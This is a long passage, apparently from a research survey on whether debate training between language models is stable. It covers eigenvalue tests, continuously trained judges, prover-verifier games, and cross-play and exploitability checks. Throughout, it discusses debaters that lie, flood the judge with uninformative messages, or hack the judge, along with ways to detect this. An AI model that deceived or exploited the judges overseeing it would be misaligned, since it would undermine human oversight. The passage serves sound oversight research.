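At stable points that are not Nash equilibria, checking the eigenvalues at each moment does not guarantee stability as the judge changes. *A Treatise on Stability of Autonomous and Non-autonomous Systems* (2013) gives a linear system whose eigenvalues are both always −1 but whose solutions grow without bound, because the coupling between its two variables grows exponentially. Sufficiently slow change rules this out. *Further Results on Lyapunov Functions for Slowly Time-Varying Systems*, by Mazenc and Malisoff, describes the usual approach of proving stability with time held fixed and then extending it to the slowly changing system. A lemma in *The impact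 of high frequency-based stability on the onset of action potentials* (2024), a paper on neuron models, gives an explicit limit on the rate of change for linear systems. In the present notation, if P is the solution of JᵀP + PJ = −I, stability carries over as long as the norm of dP/dt stays below 1. Weak damping makes P large and sensitive to changes in J, so the judge must change more slowly.

Without damping, as at the mixed equilibria of an unpenalised debate, whether training converges depends on the update rule. Feng and colleagues study games of the form V = xᵀAy in which A changes over time. If the sizes of the changes add up to a finite total, optimistic and extragradient updates both converge. But in a game whose payoff reverses sign at every step, optimistic updates diverge at any step size, while extragradient still converges. Optimistic updates use the previous gradient to predict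 the next one, and here that prediction always has the wrong sign.

### A judge that trains continuously

Write ω for the judge's weights, ℓ(x, y, ω) for the loss that it descends, and κ for its learning rate relative to the debaters'. The Jacobian becomes

$$J_3=\begin{pmatrix}V_{xx}&V_{xy}&V_{x\omega}\\-V_{yx}&-V_{yy}&-V_{y\omega}\\-\kappa\,\ell_{\omega x}&-\kappa\,\ell_{\omega y}&-\kappa\,\ell_{\omega\omega}\end{pmatrix}.$$

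The new blocks are no harder to define than the old ones. For instance, ℓ_ωx is the average of g s_xᵀ, where g is the gradient of the judge's loss on one debate and s_x is the proposer's score function. This assumes that the judge trains only on current debates. If it also trains on stored debates, the state should include those too. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) mentions a similar device, which treats a game that reacts to its players as additional "hidden" players.

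The theorem that strict Nash equilibria are stable no longer applies, because the judge's loss is not the opposite of either debater's reward. Let x now measure how confident the proposer sounds, and ω how much the judge likes confidence, with

$$\dot x=-\mu x+c\,\omega,\qquad \dot\omega=\kappa\,(d\,x-\nu\,\omega),$$

where μ, ν and c are positive. Each learner alone would settle. Together they are stable exactly when cd < μν. If d is negative, the judge grows more suspicious of confidence as the proposer uses more of it, and the pair is always stable, though it may spiral. If d is positive, the judge comes to like whatever it sees more of. Once cd exceeds μν, the two run away together, and changing κ does not help.

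The sign of d depends on where the judge's labels come from. A judge that learns from its own verdicts risks a positive d. Chu and colleagues instead trained their judge to prefer the solver's answer to the task writer's, and an answer assembled from subtasks to one written in a single attempt. These labels were far from perfect. Claude Opus 4.8, when asked to compare the pairs, preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round, and more than half the time only from the fourth round on.

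Training may oscillate even when the judge has an independent standard. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes a judge that trained alongside a language model writing grant texts. The rate at which the model fooled the judge repeatedly dropped and recovered. Weakly damped rotation would produce this pattern, but ordinary training noise might too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reports a convergence analysis for another model and judge trained together, but leaves open whether such training is stable at scale.

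### What Anil and colleagues proved about learned judges

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyses a game between a learned judge and a proposer, with no critic. The proposer is always rewarded for a "yes", while the judge is trained on the correct answers. The paper compares eight versions of the game, which differ in which player chooses a strategy first and when the players see the question.

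If the judge chooses its strategy first and sees the question only afterwards, the equilibria are exactly the reliable protocols, in which a proposer can prove every true "yes" and no proposer can prove a false one. If both choose at once, before seeing the question, every reliable protocol is still an equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium in which the judge ignores the proposer. If the proposer chooses first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, which Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

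They prove convergence only for a very small example. The proposer sees a bit and is trained to make the judge, which sees only the proposer's message, answer 1. The proposer can send either a proof of the bit's true value or a neutral message. With simultaneous play, gradient descent leads the proposer to send the proof whenever the bit is 1, and the judge to answer 1 (almost always) only when it receives that proof. The theorem is stated for "reasonable learning rates", but its proof assumes that the judge learns much faster than the proposer and adds an entropy term that keeps the judge from becoming certain. The proof does not use eigenvalues. It follows the sign of the proposer's gradient until the probability of sending the proof reaches 1, which with softmax outputs would require infinite logits.

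When the proposer leads, the same example ends with only neutral messages, at any learning rate. This is consistent with Fiez and Ratliff's theorem, which links stability under a large learning-rate ratio to Stackelberg equilibria with the slower player as leader, because the theorem covers zero-sum games. In those games, the follower's best reply makes the payoff's gradient with respect to the follower's weights zero, so the leader's ordinary gradient is already correct to first order. Anil and colleagues' judge minimises a loss of its own, so the proposer's ordinary gradient leaves out the effect of its messages on the judge's later training. A leading proposer takes this effect into account. The more often it proves a 1, the more a neutral message suggests a 0, and under their logarithmic loss this raises the proposer's loss by more than the proofs reduce it. An engineer who let the proposer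 differentiate through the judge's updates could therefore lose the good outcome and end up with only neutral messages.

Debate usually rewards the share of favourable verdicts, which weakens this incentive. If the judge's probability of saying "yes" is calibrated, it averages to the true share of positive cases whatever messages are sent, so a leading proposer would be indifferent between messages. In a debate the proposer also chooses the answer, so it could raise that average only by being right more often. But calibrating the judge requires correct labels, which debate is meant to do without.

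In their experiment on the small example, Anil and colleagues updated the judge five times for each proposer update. They then froze the judge and trained the proposer against it, and the judge still accepted no false proofs. In a second task, locating a plus sign in an image, the judge's performance fluctuated throughout training, and they reported the best checkpoint from four random seeds. These results show that training can find a reliable judge, but not that the judge would stay reliable as training continued.

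### When one learner sets another's reward

Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) prove in *DARC* that a learner's gradient can become outdated as soon as another learner changes. In their model, a question writer gets the highest reward when the solver answers half its questions correctly. A solver of ability φ answers a question of difficulty τ correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^{τ−φ}), so the writer's ideal difficulty is φ. Suppose φ = 0 and the questions have difficulty 0.4. The solver gets 40% of them right, and the writer's gradient points towards easier questions. If the solver's ability then rises to 1, the solver gets 65% right, and the writer should have made its questions harder. In general, whenever the difficulty lies between the solver's old and new abilities, a small enough step that improves the writer's current objective lowers its objective after the solver's change.

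This reversal is a form of lag and does not make the system unstable. Any learner between the old rest point and the new one will have moved the wrong way, even if it later converges. If the questions are too easy both before and after the solver improves, the gradient does not reverse.

Fan and colleagues also reproduced R-Zero, which alternates between training a question writer and a solver. They tested every round's solver on every round's questions. Later questions were not consistently harder, nor later solvers consistently better, as they would be if the loop were working as intended. The third writer's questions were harder, the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. Solvers averaged about 44% on questions from their own round, with no sign of convergence to 50%.

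This shows that R-Zero did not settle, but it does not show that reversed gradients were the cause. R-Zero scores answers by majority vote among the solver's own samples, while Fan and colleagues measured accuracy against another model's labels, so even a settled loop might not reach 50% on their measure. To fix this, they train the writer first, against a fixed estimate of difficulty, and then train the solver. With a 4-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 52.2% on their benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for R-Zero, but it also had access to outside documents.

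For debate, the theorem is a reason to be careful about when the judge is updated. If a debater has nearly adapted to one judge, its next steps may be in the wrong direction for the new one. The theorem matters less for the critic's opposition to the proposer, since neither tries to hold the other at a 50% success rate. The equivalent of Fan and colleagues' remedy would be to freeze the judge.

### When the training data change too

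Other parts of a run can change besides the judge. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), one model acted as both task writer, writing short programs, and solver, predicting their output, with a different prompt for each role. A filter admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The solver was rewarded either for correctness or for agreement among 16 of its own answers. Pu and colleagues also varied the task writer's reward, which is why the results below are given as ranges.

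| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in a small artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correctness | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | Correctness | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |
| Before training | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more for stability than the reward does. In Python, every run without the filter collapsed. But in the artificial language, where every valid program has exactly one output, a solver with a correctness reward did not need the filter. Training seems to need questions with definite answers, and the filter is one way to get them.

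Once all 16 answers agree, the agreement reward is at its maximum and the gradient vanishes, whether or not the answer is right. Small disturbances need not dislodge the model from this state, so the collapse is not a failure of local stability. Pu and colleagues also found that, in Python without the filter, a task writer whose reward used the true outputs led the solver to this state faster. They suggest that clean, well-structured tasks make agreement easier to reach.

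They then let a fraction of the invalid programs through the filter and rewarded the solver for agreement. When 5% got through, the gap between reward and true accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out Python tasks barely changed. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%. An average that included other kinds of task dropped below its starting value only at 70%. When they let no invalid programs through for the first 150 steps and 5% after that, held-out accuracy at step 500 was 0.481 instead of 0.686. So either it matters when the invalid programs are introduced, or results vary considerably between runs.

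Running an interpreter can't settle a debate about a hard question, so the filter has no exact counterpart in debate. An engineer could admit only questions on which independent human raters agree, but this might exclude the questions for which debate would be most useful. The agreement reward applies more directly. A learned judge trained on the majority of its own verdicts would likewise be rewarded for being consistent at the expense of being right.

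### Which changes the theory can absorb

The theory applies to a judge that changes rarely or slowly, as long as the debaters are near a strict local Nash equilibrium with appreciable curvature in every direction that affects behaviour. It also applies to a judge that trains continuously, if the engineer can write down the judge's loss and include its weights in J. Both cases need damping, which in debate comes mostly from the KL penalty, so a run without a KL penalty has little protection against even a small change in the judge.

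Larger changes to the judge can take the run to a different rest point, and we can't predict this from any matrix computed at the old one. The theory also can't represent an engineer who retrains the judge whenever someone notices a new hack. The decision to retrain depends on the debaters' behaviour, so it is part of the feedback loop, but it doesn't follow a gradient that we could differentiate.

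## Measuring the eigenvalues in a large language model

Suppose the judge is frozen and the run has a rest point. Size is still a problem, because the game Jacobian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. But the test requires only the eigenvalues, and some methods compute them without storing the matrix.

### Products in place of entries

These matrix-free methods need only the product Jv of the matrix with a vector v. The product is the rate at which the game gradient F changes as the weights z move in the direction v, so one can estimate it from the gradients at two nearby points:

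$$Jv \approx \frac{F(z+\varepsilon v)-F(z-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

This takes two gradient evaluations. The result has one number per weight, so for a billion weights it is 4 GB in 32-bit floating point.

The simplest such method is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix until the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) dominates. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) uses it to track a network's curvature during training. Each calculation starts from the previous eigenvectors, so it generally needs only one to three iterations. A stability test, though, usually needs a different eigenvalue. If J has eigenvalues −100 and 0.01, power iteration finds −100, but the rest point is unstable because of the 0.01.

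The Lanczos method gets more information from the same products. It starts from a random vector q₁ of length 1, multiplies it by the matrix, removes the part that lies along q₁, and rescales what is left to get q₂. It then multiplies q₂ by the matrix, removes the parts along q₁ and q₂, and rescales to get q₃, and so on. After m steps, an m × m matrix describes how the full matrix acts on these vectors, and its eigenvalues approximate the outermost eigenvalues of the full matrix. If the full matrix is symmetric, each new product is already perpendicular to all but the last two vectors, so the program can discard the older ones.

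Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, applied this method to language models with up to about 100 billion weights. They studied the Hessian, the symmetric matrix of second derivatives of a single loss, which equals J up to sign when there is only one learner. The finite difference suits large models, whose weights are split across many processors, because each processor can shift its own piece of the weights and run the ordinary gradient code twice. For a model with 32 billion weights, multiplying the Hessian by a vector took 9.4 seconds on eight GPUs with a batch of 64 texts, and 5.2 seconds on sixteen GPUs with a batch of 72. The rest of the Lanczos procedure added less than 2% to the time in the two cases they timed.

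If ε is too large, the fourth derivatives of the loss distort the result, and if it is too small, the two gradients are almost equal and subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error. Granziol and Juarev estimate that the best ε gives an error of around 10⁻⁵ in float32 and 10⁻² in bfloat16. In tests on a model with 160 million weights, clear structure appeared only for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

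The largest model they measured was OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights, using ten Lanczos steps at ε = 10⁻⁴. A vector of length 1 with equal components in 120 billion directions has components of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so each weight should have moved by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But for a weight near 0.02, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so many of the weights may not have moved at all. The problem is far worse in bfloat16, where the gaps are 65,000 times wider. Granziol and Juarev also call this spectrum only indicative, but their reason is that they do not know what data the model was trained on.

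Automatic differentiation avoids the displacement. The program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates again. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, used this method for an earlier measurement on a model with 70 billion weights. This method needs more memory, and standard software for splitting up large models discards information that the second differentiation requires.

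We also can't make the problem smaller by testing J one layer at a time. Granziol and Juarev compared the full product with one that ignored the interactions between layers. For a model with 600 million weights and 28 layers, the relative error was 94%. For a model with 1.3 billion weights that had been fine-tuned on code, the error was 121%, and the two products pointed in almost unrelated directions.

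### Eigenvalues near zero

These methods all find extreme eigenvalues well, but the stability of a debate probably depends on eigenvalues close to zero. In the honest-or-lie game with a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the eigenvalue at the nearly pure equilibrium was −0.00066. If the same matrix also had an eigenvalue of −100, Lanczos would need several hundred steps to distinguish −0.00066 from zero, because the number of steps grows roughly with the square root of the ratio between the two eigenvalues.

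Well before that, rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, and the method then finds copies of eigenvalues it has already found. Granziol calls these copies ghosts. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, he saw several after 25 steps, and he recommends fewer than 20 steps unless the program keeps all the vectors and corrects them.

Granziol's measurements on the 70-billion-weight model show how hard it is to resolve eigenvalues near zero. The spectrum extended to about −82,000, but nearly all of its mass sat in a peak near zero. One measurement put the peak at 0.01 and another at about 10⁻⁶, and Granziol leaves open whether the true value is zero. The difference may not matter much for a single learner. In a debate, however, the rest point would be unstable if the value were +10⁻⁶ and stable if it were −10⁻⁶. An exact zero might come from a harmless direction in which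 the weights change but the policy does not.

### What changes when there are two players

The game Jacobian is not symmetric, so the short Lanczos recurrence no longer works. The usual replacement is the Arnoldi method, which makes each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so it has to store them all. For a model with 30 billion weights, each vector takes 120 GB in float32, and 50 of them take 6 TB. A cluster that can train such a model could hold that much. Granziol and Juarev found that storing the vectors in bfloat16 barely changed the spectrum of their smallest model, which suggests that 3 TB could be enough.

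Errors are a bigger problem. If the matrix is symmetric, an error of size 0.01 moves no eigenvalue by more than 0.01. Without symmetry, the eigenvalues can move much further. Take the game

$$V = 0.95x^2+2xy+1.05y^2,\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}1.9&2\\-2&-2.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are −0.1, so the origin is stable. But if the entry −2 is measured as −1.99, an error of half a percent, the computed eigenvalues are about −0.24 and +0.04, and the origin appears unstable.

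Even correct eigenvalues do not rule out temporary growth. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026), a study of networks that simulate physical systems, notes that for matrices like this one the eigenvalues limit growth only in the long run. In the game above, a disturbance with equal x and y components grows almost fifteenfold before it dies away. That growth may carry the weights out of the neighbourhood in which the linear approximation holds.

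The engineer can avoid both difficulties at a strict local Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the symmetric part of J is block-diagonal, with blocks V_xx and −V_yy. Each block is the Hessian of one player's own reward, so Lanczos applies and small errors have small effects. To measure V_xx, the engineer shifts only the proposer's weights and records only the proposer's gradient. If both blocks are negative definite by more than the measurement error, the equilibrium is stable, and the engineer doesn't need the complex eigenvalues. The test cannot establish the stability of points that are not Nash equilibria, like the one above. It also fails at the mixed equilibria of an unpenalised debate, where both blocks are zero on the policy.

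Accounting for the optimiser's state adds little work. Adam's diagonal matrix of scaling factors, P, turns J into PJ, which the engineer can measure by rescaling each product. The quadratic equation for Adam's memory then converts each eigenvalue of PJ into growth factors for the actual update. *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* (Feng, Ou and Wang, 2026) proves a formula of this kind for Adam with exact gradients. With the scaling factors set to 1, the formula gives a largest stable step of 0.0105 for the damped game with eigenvalues −0.1 ± i, the same as the quadratic equation gives. With sampled gradients, P depends on the noise, so the engineer has to take it from the training run.

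### Measurements in image GANs

Researchers have measured game Jacobians, but for GANs rather than language models. In the main study, *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Berard, Gidel and colleagues trained two types of GAN on a mixture of Gaussians, on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs to test whether the rotation known from toy games also occurs in GANs.

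One of Berard and colleagues' tools needs no second derivatives. They drew a straight line from the weights early in training to the weights at the end, and measured the angle between this line and the game gradient at points along it. The gradient runs along the line if the end point simply attracts the players, and is perpendicular to the line if they circle the end point. They found significant rotation around the stable points in various types of GAN.

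Berard and colleagues also computed eigenvalues and found that the players had reached points that appeared stable but were not local Nash equilibria, because the generator could have lowered its loss if the discriminator had stayed fixed. The images were still excellent, and the researchers conclude that reaching a Nash equilibrium may matter less than people assume. In debate, therefore, the shortcut of checking the players' own Hessians could well miss a stable point.

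*Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) tracks the eigenvalues of a GAN through training. They differed by orders of magnitude and grew as training went on, and their angles in the complex plane spread out, so a measurement halfway through a run is a poor guide to the end of it. *Limited-Memory LRSGA* (2025) estimates the leading eigenvalues from a reduced, low-rank version of the Jacobian and classifies training as stable if none has magnitude above 1. This is the correct criterion for discrete steps, but the reduced matrix can leave out the unstable direction.

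Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for a game between language models. The GAN studies had an advantage because the discriminator's score is a differentiable function of the image, so the generator's gradient can be computed by backpropagating through the discriminator. Debate training has to estimate the gradient from sampled text and a verdict.

### The price of sampled debates

A training step that samples 512 debates might realistically cost about $2.50 for a model with 30 billion weights, roughly a tenth of them active for each token. A run of 100 steps would then cost $250. Each Arnoldi step needs one product Jv, which takes two gradients, so 50 Arnoldi steps would also cost $250. If the gradients were exact, the measurement would double the cost of the run, which is expensive for a routine check but acceptable for a single important test.

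Sampled gradients are noisy, however, and the finite difference magnifies the noise. Let σ² be the variance of one debate's contribution to some component of the gradient. The average over N debates has variance σ²/N. The difference between two independent averages has variance 2σ²/N, and dividing by 2ε gives

$$\text{variance of the estimate}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\varepsilon^2N}.$$

A standard error of δ therefore requires N = σ²/(2ε²δ²) debates at each of the two points, so halving the displacement ε quadruples the number of debates.

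The honest-or-lie game gives a sense of scale. At its mixed equilibrium, the proposer wins 72.5% of the time and is honest 75% of the time. With one yes-or-no verdict per debate, and the average reward subtracted, the variance of the proposer's gradient is

$$\sigma^2 = 0.725\cdot0.275\cdot0.75\cdot0.25\approx0.037.$$

To estimate the mixed derivative, 0.0164, to within 10%, we could shift the critic's weight by 0.1 each way, which moves its attack rate between about 11.4% and 13.6%. This would take about 690,000 debates at each point, more than 1,300 times the ordinary batch. At the price above, this single entry of a two-by-two matrix would cost about $6,800. Shifting the weight by 0.5 would cut the cost by a factor of 25 but make the result less accurate in other ways. Shifting it by only 0.01 would multiply the cost by 100.

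This noise arises because the two gradients come from different debates, so their random variation does not cancel when we subtract. We can avoid most of it by sampling debates once, at the rest point, and reusing them for both displaced gradients. For each gradient, we weight each debate by its probability under the displaced models divided by its probability at the rest point. The noise then no longer grows as ε shrinks. As ε approaches zero, each debate contributes its reward times the product of the two players' score functions, as in the sampling formula for V_xy. In the example, about 2,450 debates are enough, and they cost $12.

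Work on single-player training suggests that reusing responses is also fast. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) train language models on mathematics so that the reward changes little when the weights move. Every few steps, the program shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the reward fastest, computes a second gradient from the same responses, and applies it at the original weights. The difference between the two gradients is effectively a matrix-free product. On a model with 3 billion weights, the second gradient lengthened a step from 90.17 to 90.56 seconds, or by 0.43%. Generating the responses evidently took most of the time. A service that charges by the token may add much more than 0.43% to the bill for the extra gradient.

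The advantage shrinks as the text gets longer. In the toy game, each player makes one choice, which affects the verdict. A direction in a language model's weight space usually changes the probabilities of many tokens, most of them irrelevant to who wins. The scores of these irrelevant tokens average out to zero but add noise to every debate. The table shows how many debates are needed for the same 10% accuracy if the two directions also shift the probabilities of 1,000 irrelevant tokens in the answer and 100 in the critique by similar amounts.

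| | Only the decisive choices | With the irrelevant tokens |
|---|---|---|
| New debates at each point | 1.4 million ($6,800) | 1.4 billion ($6.8 million) |
| Same debates, reweighted | 2,450 ($12) | 150 million ($750,000) |

These figures depend on the assumed values, and better estimators would lower them. For example, averaging several verdicts per debate removes part of the noise. But the figures are for only one entry of Jv, and Arnoldi uses the whole vector to build its next direction. If Jv is mostly noise, the next direction will be too.

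Using one fixed batch for all the products makes them consistent with each other, but they then describe the Jacobian of that batch, whose eigenvalues can have the wrong sign. In the sampling formula for V_xx, each debate the proposer wins adds positive curvature along that debate's score vector, and each debate it loses adds negative curvature. Kim and colleagues argue that the formula's other term, containing the second derivatives of log π, cancels to leading order within a group of responses. When there are far more weights than debates, the score vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the positive and negative contributions can't cancel. The estimated matrix then has about one positive eigenvalue for every debate the proposer won, even if the true V_xx is zero. Doubling the number of debates only halves these false eigenvalues. An engineer who trusted them would conclude that the proposer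 could always gain by changing its weights.

Something similar happens in ordinary language modelling. Granziol measured the Hessian of a model with 12 billion weights on a small sample of its training data and found negative eigenvalues, which would mean that the model was not at a minimum. The negative eigenvalues disappeared with a larger sample. But Granziol and Juarev saw no meaningful change in the spectrum of the 160-million-weight model when they used 30 times as much data. Debate is likely to be harder because it supplies only one verdict for perhaps a thousand tokens, whereas ordinary text supplies a correct answer for every token.

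### Measuring only part of the matrix

Because noise makes J hard to measure, the natural step is to measure it in only a few directions. An engineer might pick one direction that makes the proposer more honest and one that makes the critic more aggressive, and measure the two-by-two matrix that describes how they interact. The reweighted estimate then needs only two numbers per debate, the components of the players' scores along these directions. If the directions mostly affect the tokens that decide the verdict, the requirements are closer to those in the left column of the table than to those in the right.

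Melo, Abate and Gal (2025) show in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* that a partial measurement can be useful when there is a single learner. They consider the full matrix infeasible, so they model only the last layer, where simple formulas give the gradient and the curvature. Before each update, they estimate how much it would change the reward and the policy, and drop the tokens that seem likely to destabilize training. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics, using five times the standard learning rate and one-twelfth of the standard batch size. The ordinary algorithms collapsed under these settings, but the version with curvature checks did not, while rejecting at most about 8% of the tokens. It reached the same accuracy as standard training with up to 30 times fewer responses.

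The predicted change in the policy was very large in the runs that collapsed and small in those that didn't, so even a crude curvature estimate helped distinguish them. However, this is evidence about stability in the engineer's sense, which concerns steps that are too long. A single learner maximizing a fixed reward has no rotation to detect. For two debaters, the same method would also have to include the mixed derivatives.

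Adapters offer a cleaner way to shrink the problem. If training changes only the adapter weights, as in the experiments of Piche and colleagues, a test on those weights covers the whole game. With 10 million adapter weights, a vector takes 40 MB, so storing hundreds of them for Arnoldi is easy. But every gradient still has to pass through the full model, and irrelevant tokens still add noise. If the real run trains all the weights, a test on adapters measures a different, smaller game.

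Measuring the symmetric matrix V_xx in only some directions can rule out a Nash equilibrium but can't confirm one. If V curves upwards in any measured direction, the proposer could gain by moving that way, whatever happens in the other directions. A positive measurement of J in one direction, however, doesn't show that the point is unstable. In the game V = x²/2 + 2xy + 3y²/2, measuring J along x alone gives +1, which looks unstable, but the origin is stable because y reacts. Measuring a few stable directions also doesn't rule out an unstable one that nobody measured.

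Averages over all directions have the same weakness. The trace of J equals the sum of its eigenvalues, and one can estimate it from products with random vectors. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) uses a trace of at most zero as a necessary condition for stability in two-player games, with J adjusted for finite steps. A positive trace therefore proves instability, but a negative trace is only weak evidence of stability, because the sum of a billion negative eigenvalues and one positive one can easily be negative. Kim and colleagues also used an average to check their method. They shifted the weights at random and measured how much the loss rose on a fixed batch, which was 0.44 after ordinary training and 0.06 after training with their method. This is good evidence that the loss is flat in typical directions, but the direction that matters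 in a debate may be very atypical.

For the cycle that Irving and colleagues described, the important direction is the critic's skill at catching lies. In the penalised game where the proposer lies once in 22,000 answers, a batch of 512 debates has only a 2% chance of containing a lie. If it contains none, the measured curvature in that direction is exactly zero. The engineer could get a sound estimate from far fewer debates by adding lies to the batch and giving them a correspondingly small weight. But the eigenvalue there is on the order of −10⁻¹¹, and an error of 10⁻⁵ in the product would be about a million times larger.

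## Testing stability by watching how the debaters behave

If measuring the eigenvalues takes too much compute, an engineer can save copies of the debaters during a run, have them debate each other, and check whether they behave as if training had settled. These tests need only debates and verdicts, but they all miss some kinds of instability. The proposer's win rate against the current critic is the easiest number to get, and it misses the most.

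### Why a steady win rate proves nothing

In the honest-or-lie game without a KL penalty, the debaters circle a mixed equilibrium. In terms of their departures from it (75% honesty and 12.5% attacks), the payoff is

$$V = 0.725 + 0.8\,(p-0.75)(a-0.125).$$

The win rate depends on the product of the two departures from equilibrium, so it hardly changes when both are small. The table shows how easily different measurements would detect a loop on which honesty swings between 65% and 82% and the attack rate between 8% and 19%. The last column gives the number of debates, with one yes-or-no verdict each, at which the largest departure from the equilibrium value would equal two standard errors.

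| Measurement | Largest departure from equilibrium | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate between the current debaters | 0.23 points | 150,000 |
| Win rate between debaters saved at different times | 0.51 points | 30,000 |
| Win rate against a critic newly trained to beat this proposer | 7 points | 180 |
| Share of critiques that attack | 6.4 points | 150 |
| Share of honest answers | 10 points | 90 |

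Counting the debaters' actions is a far more sensitive test of stability here than counting their wins. The attack rate can be measured from the text alone, but measuring the share of honest answers requires an answer key.

Optimiser statistics can mislead in the same way. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained one language model both to write misleading hints for mathematics problems and to solve the problems despite the hints. An answer checker supplied the rewards, so there was no judge to hack. They checked a model with 7 billion weights for instability over a long run of about 2,100 updates. The KL divergence per update never exceeded 0.0029, gradient norms stayed below 0.85, and clipping almost never occurred in the solver's updates. These figures support their description of the updates as numerically stable.

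But these figures only show that no single update was too large. They would look just as good if the hint writer and the solver were circling. In the game V = xy, for example, the players circle forever under continuous learning while the gradient keeps a constant length. Small steps can also add up to a large change. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a hundred equal steps in one direction, each with a divergence of 0.0001, produce a divergence of about 1 from the starting point.

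Zhang and colleagues also report that the solver kept doing worse with hints than without them, and conclude that the hint writer remained effective. They support this by comparing runs. When the untrained model wrote the hints in advance, the share of training steps on which hints cut accuracy by more than five points fell from 8.7% in the first half of training to 3.9% in the second. When the hint writer kept learning, the share rose from 18.4% to 20.4%. So a solver learns to resist a fixed set of hints, but a hint writer that keeps learning finds others that work. These could be new tricks or old ones that the solver no longer resists. Testing the solver from late in training on hints from early in training would help tell which.

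### Playing checkpoints against each other

This kind of comparison is called cross-play. The engineer saves both debaters at regular intervals (each saved copy is a checkpoint), plays every saved proposer against every saved critic on the same held-out questions, and puts the proposer's win rates in a table. A debater has been learning if its later checkpoints do better than its earlier ones against the same opponent, which for the critic means a lower proposer win rate. If later checkpoints do worse, the debater has lost some ability, and repeated gains and losses suggest a cycle.

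To test for the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, the most informative match is between a late critic and an early proposer that still lies. If the late critic catches fewer of these lies than a critic from the middle of the run, it is losing the ability to catch them. Matches against the current proposer would not reveal this loss, because that proposer tells no lies.

A full table of 20 proposers and 20 critics has 400 cells. Playing only neighbouring checkpoints against each other fills far fewer cells, but makes a slow cycle much harder to detect. Suppose one cycle takes the whole run and checkpoints are 5% of the run apart. The debaters then move 18 degrees around the cycle between checkpoints, and no win rate changes by more than about 31% of the cycle's amplitude. Win rates half a cycle apart can differ by twice the amplitude, so detecting the cycle from neighbours takes about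 forty times as many debates.

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints can also mislead. A player who moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock beats the previous version every time but loses to the version two steps back, so matches between neighbours alone make the cycle look like endless progress. A cycle that takes exactly 5% of the run returns to the same place at every checkpoint, so it looks like no movement at all.

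Arnesen and colleagues played a full round-robin between checkpoints of their debaters, with each question debated twice so that the debaters could swap sides. They converted the results into Elo scores, a single number per player, where the difference between two players' scores predicts who wins. Training raised a debater's implied chance of beating an average opponent from 31% to 67%. This is good evidence of learning, but Elo scores can't represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, because all three moves would get the same score.

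The engineer should therefore keep the original table. If one Elo score per player explains the results, the log-odds that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A must add up to zero, because each is proportional to the difference between two players' scores. If the sum differs from zero by more than sampling noise can explain, the three players form a cycle. This does not prove that training itself is cycling, since it may have passed through such a triple only once.

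### Training a fresh opponent against a frozen debater

Cross-play only includes opponents that the run produced. A stricter test is to freeze the proposer and train a new critic solely to beat it, then do the same with the roles reversed. With one side frozen, the game becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, without rotation. The gains that the new critic and the new proposer make over the ones they replace together estimate exploitability. *NashPG* (2025) repeats this test at every checkpoint it evaluates, each time with a newly initialised opponent.

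Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, checked the method on games small enough to solve exactly. In Leduc poker, a small card game, their learned opponents achieved 86% of the exact exploitability of a player that moved at random, and 93% of that of a trained player. In a much larger poker game, they achieved only 69% against a player that always called. Their results also show that testing a player against one strong opponent can understate how exploitable it is. A near-optimal Leduc player beat the trained player by 0.72 per game, while opponents trained against that player won about 2.2 per game on average.

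Repeating the test during a training run shows whether the debaters are becoming harder to beat. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), opponents trained against an early checkpoint of a Liar's Poker program earned about 1.0 unit per round, compared with about 0.25 against later checkpoints.

A trained opponent may miss the best reply, so its gain is only a lower bound on the largest possible gain, as *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) notes. With language models, the largest possible gain could be much higher than the measured one, because training will probably not find a winning style of critique that the starting model never produces. Starting fresh critics from several different models would help, but each critic needs its own training run, which could take about as much compute as the run under test.

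A gain may also mean that the new critic has found a flaw in the judge instead of one in the proposer, so it should face the same word limits and penalties as in the original run. Timbers and colleagues point out that exploitability is a poor measure of strength, since a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to beat the program.

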